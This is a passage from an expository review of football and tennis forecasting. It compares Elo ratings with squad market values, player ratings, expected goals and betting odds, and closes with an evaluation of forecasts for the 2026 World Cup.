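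Csurilla and Csató compared these squad values with Elo ratings in the Champions League and Europa League, the two main competitions for European clubs. Their data cover 1,503 matches from 2020–21 to 2024–25, with both measures available for 1,394. They took each club's Elo rating on 1 September and its squad value from the previous season, and kept both fixed until the following summer.

The model uses the logarithm of each squad's value, so its predictions depend on the ratio of the two values. A ratio of four to one is about one standard deviation in the data, as is an Elo gap of 169 points. The team with the more valuable squad usually has the higher Elo rating too, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.88.

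For each season, they fitted the models to all earlier seasons and then forecast every match. They scored the forecasts for the last two seasons, which had 600 matches. The ranked probability scores are multiplied by 100.

| Forecast | Ranked probability score | Log loss | Most likely result happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies | 23.07 | 1.029 | 51.0% |
| Elo | 19.73 | 0.932 | 55.8% |
| Squad market values | 19.53 | 0.928 | 57.7% |
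| One model with both | 19.54 | 0.926 | 56.0% |
| Average of the Elo and market-value forecasts | 19.43 | 0.923 | 56.8% |

Elo and market values each improved on past frequencies by more than three points. They differed from each other by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.30, so the data don't show that either is better. The average of the two forecasts beat Elo by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just statistically significant. It also beat market values by 0.10, but with the same standard error that difference is not significant.

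The better measure also changed from one season to the next. Elo did better in 2023–24, scoring 18.29 against 18.51 for market values. Market values did better in 2024–25, scoring about 20.2 against 20.7 for Elo, as inferred from the overall figures.

Csurilla and Csató also used earlier seasons to weight the two forecasts. This gave Elo 60% to 65% of the weight and did slightly worse than a plain average. The plain average also scored best in all seven smaller samples they tried, such as those without finals, without second legs or without matches that went to extra time.

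All of these forecasts underestimated the home side's chance of winning. In matches where the averaged forecast gave the home side a 20% to 40% chance, the mean forecast was 31%, but the home side won 38% of the time. This may be partly because the models were trained on seasons when home advantage was smaller. The best-fitting home advantage, estimated from earlier matches with normal crowds, was 40 Elo points for the 2022–23 forecasts and 73 for the 2024–25 forecasts.

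The test left out Elo's usual strength, updating after every game, so the Elo ratings were nine months old by the Champions League final in May. The market values were also out of date, because they came from the season before and did not include the summer's signings. Csurilla and Csató chose this design because they wanted to know how UEFA, the European football federation, should seed clubs before a competition starts. They conclude that Elo is good enough for that. Elo also covers every club, while 12% of the Europa League matches lacked a market value for at least one side, mostly sides with low Elo ratings.

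Peeters (2018), in *Testing the Wisdom of Crowds in the field*, found that Transfermarkt's player market values forecast national team matches more accurately than Elo or FIFA's ranking, and that betting on these forecasts would have made sizable profits. He found no evidence that users' wishful thinking about players they support made the forecasts worse. Elo was a strong benchmark, since Lasek (2013) had found that a version of it predicted international matches better than FIFA's ranking and several other ranking methods.

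Csurilla and Csató suggest that Elo does better with clubs because clubs play many more matches than national teams, though they couldn't test this. FIFA's ratings settle slowly, which fits their explanation. A player's market value, by contrast, reflects his club performances, including those in months when his country doesn't play.

Two master's theses support the result for clubs. *The wisdom of crowds and football players* (2016) forecast matches in the English, German and Spanish top divisions from 2013 to 2016. Market values were competitive with Elo but clearly worse than betting odds. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2016) looked only at the English Premier League and found that market values did not outperform Elo.

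### Ratings built from players

Market values are opinions about players, whereas plus-minus ratings, which football took from basketball, measure how the score changes while a player is on the pitch.

Arntzen and Hvattum (2021), in *Predicting match outcomes in association football using team ratings and player ratings*, forecast matches from the Elo gap between the teams and the gap between the average plus-minus ratings of the two starting line-ups. The two measures forecast results about equally well on their own, and using both gave significantly better forecasts than using either one.

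The gain makes sense because the line-up shows who is playing today, and an Elo rating doesn't. Elo may also reflect team strengths that don't come from any one player, such as a good coach. Arntzen and Hvattum tried two statistical models, one that forecast the result directly and one that simulated when each side would score, and found no significant difference between them. The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of method, as in Shi and colleagues' work on college basketball.

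Plus-minus ratings share out a team's goals among its players. Other ratings give every pass, shot and tackle a value and add up the values for each player, much as a box-score rating does in basketball. *Comparing bottom-up and top-down ratings for individual soccer players* tested both and found that plus-minus ratings forecast match results better and were more consistent when calculated from different sets of data.

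Counts of players' actions and plus-minus ratings measure partly different things. *On the relationship between +/- ratings and event-level performance statistics* found that the counts explain between 22% and 38% of the variation in plus-minus ratings. Some of the remaining variation is luck, because goals are rare, and some is probably skill that the counts miss, such as good positioning.

### Shots and expected goals

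Expected goals is football's closest equivalent to the Four Factors. Each shot gets a probability of becoming a goal, based on the quality of the chance, and a team's expected goals are the sum of these probabilities. A team with ten shots worth 0.05 each and one worth 0.4 has 0.9 expected goals, whether it scored none or three. The measure therefore leaves out most of the luck in finishing.

Csurilla and Csató's results suggest that it does. Their models also forecast the goal difference and the expected-goals difference in each match. Elo reduced the squared error by 27% for the expected-goals difference and 24% for the goal difference, compared with always forecasting the historical average. The expected-goals difference is easier to forecast because chance affects it less.

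The relative weight of the two pre-season measures also depended on whether the model explained actual or expected goals. When one model used both measures to explain actual goals, a difference of one standard deviation in Elo corresponded to 0.66 goals, compared with 0.36 for market values. For expected goals, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.38. This may be because Elo also reflects finishing and goalkeeping, which expected goals leave out.

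These tests forecast expected goals. Expected goals could also be an input to Elo if some function of the two sides' expected goals replaced each result in the update. Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, thought this could be a useful rating but couldn't try it because no public source of expected goals covered all their matches.

Nguyen and Tran did something similar with their Glicko-2 ratings for English clubs. They combined statistics from each finished match into one number, D, which is positive if the home side dominated and negative if the visitors did. They then multiplied the rating update by a weight:

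weight = 1 + κD after a home win, or 1 − κD after an away win

κ sets how much the statistics count. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the home side dominated with D = 0.6. The update is 30% larger than usual if it won and 30% smaller if it lost. The weight never falls below 0.1, so match statistics never change which side gains rating points, but a lucky win moves the ratings less than a deserved one.

Their best model combined this weight with the other football adjustments. Its Brier score was 4% better than standard Glicko-2's but still 2.8% worse than that of forecasts from betting odds, so it closed roughly 60% of the gap between standard Glicko-2 and the odds. Blending several models improved the score further only when the blend included the probabilities from the odds, and its Brier score was then about the same as that of the odds alone.

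This is evidence that better use of match data can improve an Elo-type rating, but it doesn't show how a forecast from average shots or expected goals, without any ratings, would compare with Elo. Migliorati asked the equivalent question about basketball's Four Factors.

### Tennis

Tennis suits Elo better than football does. There are no draws, line-ups or transfers.

In 2016 the statistician Stephanie Kovalchik compared eleven published ways of forecasting singles matches. Wunderlich and Memmert note that none beat betting odds. The best of the others was an Elo rating that used a player's whole career, which picked the winner in 70% of matches, according to Xie and Muppidi. They also cite Vaughan Williams and colleagues, who found that Elo-based methods generally forecast better than the official rankings.

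Xie and Muppidi compare Elo with machine learning on detailed match statistics. Their study forecasts matches already under way, so it shows how useful a pre-match rating is once richer data start to arrive, but it doesn't test pre-match forecasts. They used point-by-point records of 8,222 men's and women's matches from the Grand Slams, the four biggest tennis tournaments. They trained their models on matches up to 2021, chose settings on 2022 matches, and tested on matches from 2023 and 2024.

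Most of the models calculate the chance of winning a match from each player's chance of winning a point on serve and the rules of scoring. They use Elo to adjust the chances of winning those points. In the version used a quarter of the way through a match, equal players each win 64% of the points on their own serve. A lead of 200 Elo points raises the better player's figure to 66.6% and lowers the other's to 61.4%. These small differences add up over a match, which averages 183 points in the data.

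The machine-learning model learned from the score and from live statistics, such as each player's points won on serve, each player's aces, and rally length, but it used no Elo ratings. The table gives the share of matches in which each model picked the eventual winner.

| Model | After 25% of the match | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 68.5% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| Score and Elo | 75.8% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
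| Score, Elo and points won on serve so far | 75.6% | 79.5% | 87.2% |
| Machine learning on score and live statistics | 69.4% | 79.2% | 87.4% |
| Machine learning on everything | 76.1% | 82.2% | 88.3% |

A quarter of the way through a match, adding Elo ratings to the score improved prediction accuracy by about seven percentage points, while adding live statistics improved it by only one. By three-quarters of the way through, the machine-learning model without Elo had become slightly more accurate than the simple model with it. The test set had about 975 matches, so each early accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Elo's early advantage over live statistics is too large to be luck, but the smaller differences could be.

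The third model in the table shows why statistics from early in a match help so little. It estimates each player's serving strength as a weighted average of the pre-match figure from Elo and the share of points won on serve so far. With the weights that worked best on the 2022 matches, that share counted for only about 3% of the estimate after a quarter of the match and about 63% after three-quarters. A player who wins 18 of the first 20 points on serve has mostly been lucky, just as a basketball team's shooting over a few games is mostly luck.

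### What odds contain that Elo lacks

Bookmakers and bettors know much more than the past results that Elo uses. The football data newsletter worldcupdata, in *The Group Stage Was Less Weird Than It Looked*, describes the betting price as including talent, form, injuries and line-ups. Motivation also matters, but Elo ratings don't account for it. A club that won the first leg of a two-match knockout tie may be happy to draw the second, and a club that has already qualified from its group may rest its best players.

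Odds also differ from ordinary expert opinion because a bookmaker who misjudges a match loses money. Wunderlich and Memmert cite a study in which tipsters in sports journals did worse than a rule of always picking the home team, and clearly worse than betting odds.

Wunderlich and Memmert also found a way to estimate how much of the odds' advantage comes from news about a particular match. They calculated Elo ratings in the usual way, but replaced each match's actual result with the result the odds implied before kick-off:

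implied result = probability of a home win + half the probability of a draw

Suppose two clubs have equal ratings and the home side gets 80 points for home advantage, so its expected score is 0.613. If the odds imply a 60% chance of a home win and a 23% chance of a draw, the implied result is 0.715, counting a draw as half a win. The home side's rating then rises by K × (0.715 − 0.613), or about 18 points with the study's K-factor of 175. The calculation doesn't use the actual score, so the rating rises by the same amount even if the home side loses 3–0.

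They tested this on nearly 15,000 matches from the top divisions of England, Germany, Spain and Italy and the two European competitions, from 2007–08 to 2016–17. They used the first two seasons to set each team's starting rating, the next three to fit an ordered logit model that turns rating gaps into probabilities, and the last five to score the forecasts. Their scores use base-2 logarithms, and the table converts them to the log loss used elsewhere.

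| Forecast | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Betting odds for the match | 0.956 |
| Elo updated from earlier odds | 0.964 |
| Elo updated from results and goal margins | 0.971 |
| Elo updated from results only | 0.973 |

All the differences are statistically significant. Hvattum and Arntzen had found the same order with older matches, with the odds forecasting best, then goal-based Elo, then results-only Elo. Using goal margins closed only about a tenth of the gap between results-only Elo and the odds, while using earlier odds closed half of it.

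About half of plain Elo's disadvantage therefore comes from learning about teams from results. Results are a noisy guide to strength because each is a single random draw from the possible outcomes, while the odds estimate the chance of each outcome. The other half comes from information in the odds about the match itself, including injuries, line-ups, motivation and each side's last result, which earlier odds could not reflect. Converting rating gaps to probabilities may also lose some information.

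The best K-factor was 14 for ratings updated from results and 175 for ratings updated from odds. With a K of 14, a rating needs about 50 matches, more than a full season, to close 63% of the gap to a team's true strength. With a K of 175, it needs about four. Odds allow larger updates because they are a less noisy measure of strength than results. Wunderlich and Memmert chose these values using the same matches on which they tested the forecasts, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because the odds-based ratings significantly beat the goal-based ones with every K they tried from 30 to 400.

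They give two examples of the difference, chosen because they were unusual. In February 2015 the German club Borussia Dortmund was last in its league after half a season of bad results. Its results-based rating had fallen by almost 100 points, but its odds-based rating had hardly moved. Dortmund recovered and finished second and third in the next two seasons. In 2015–16 Leicester City won the English Premier League after finishing 14th the year before. Its results-based rating rose by about 130 points and its odds-based rating by about 60. It finished 12th the next season.

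When a match already has odds, it makes sense to use them as the forecast. Odds-based ratings are more useful for matches that have no odds yet, such as the later rounds of a tournament, and for judging how good a team is after a lucky or unlucky run.

### The 2026 World Cup

Forecasters used Elo in several ways at the 2026 World Cup. Goldman Sachs simulated the tournament 50,000 times with a model of goals that started from Elo ratings, according to RealClearMarkets' *Handicapping Gold Versus Silver In the World Cup* (2026). Silver Bulletin used its PELE ratings and the market values of each country's top 23 players. *Football meets machine learning* describes a forecast that combined Elo with past results, odds from 24 bookmakers, player ratings and market values.

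Two World Cup forecasts that used only Elo ratings from international results disagreed about the favorite. The Economics Observatory, a British website, had Argentina well ahead of every other team, while the economist Stefan Szymanski had Spain well ahead (Szymanski, in *World Cup Forecasts*). Elo is a family of methods, and the choice of K-factor, the weight given to friendlies, and the first year of data can change which team ranks first.

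In the Economics Observatory's *World Cup 2026 epilogue* (2026), James Reade says that Spain controlled every match while Argentina struggled against weaker sides. The ratings did not account for how the teams played, and Spain had lost rating points by drawing 0–0 with Cape Verde in its first match, so Argentina was still slightly ahead before the final. PELE had rated Spain top before the tournament (Silver and George, *PELE International Football Rankings*, 2026). But one champion is very weak evidence for any forecast, since even a correct model usually gives its favorite much less than an even chance of winning.

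Scores for single matches are better evidence, though they cover only the early games. After the first 24, Szymanski compared his Elo forecasts with bookmakers' odds and with forecasts he had made from Transfermarkt values. The bookmakers and the market values each gave the highest probability to the actual result 13 times, and Elo did so 12 times. He also calculated the average gap between forecast and result, which was 0.241 for the bookmakers, 0.245 for market values and 0.262 for Elo. Giving every result a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.272, only slightly worse than Elo. With 24 matches, Elo's weaker result could easily be bad luck, though the order agrees with Peeters' finding for national teams.

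worldcupdata, in *How Do You Grade a Forecast?*, scored several public forecasts after 31 matches, using the Brier score summed over the three results:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Opta and Dimers, two sports-data companies | 0.571 |
| Betting market | 0.573 |
| Kalshi, a prediction market | 0.576 |
| PELE | 0.596 |
| One-third for each result | 0.667 |

PELE was 0.023 behind the betting market. If two forecasts typically differ by seven percentage points, the standard error of that gap after 31 matches is about 0.02, so the market's lead could also be luck. A single upset matters a lot in so small a sample. Spain's draw with Cape Verde, to which PELE gave an 11% chance and the market 7%, added about 0.05 to each forecaster's average, more than twice the gap between them.
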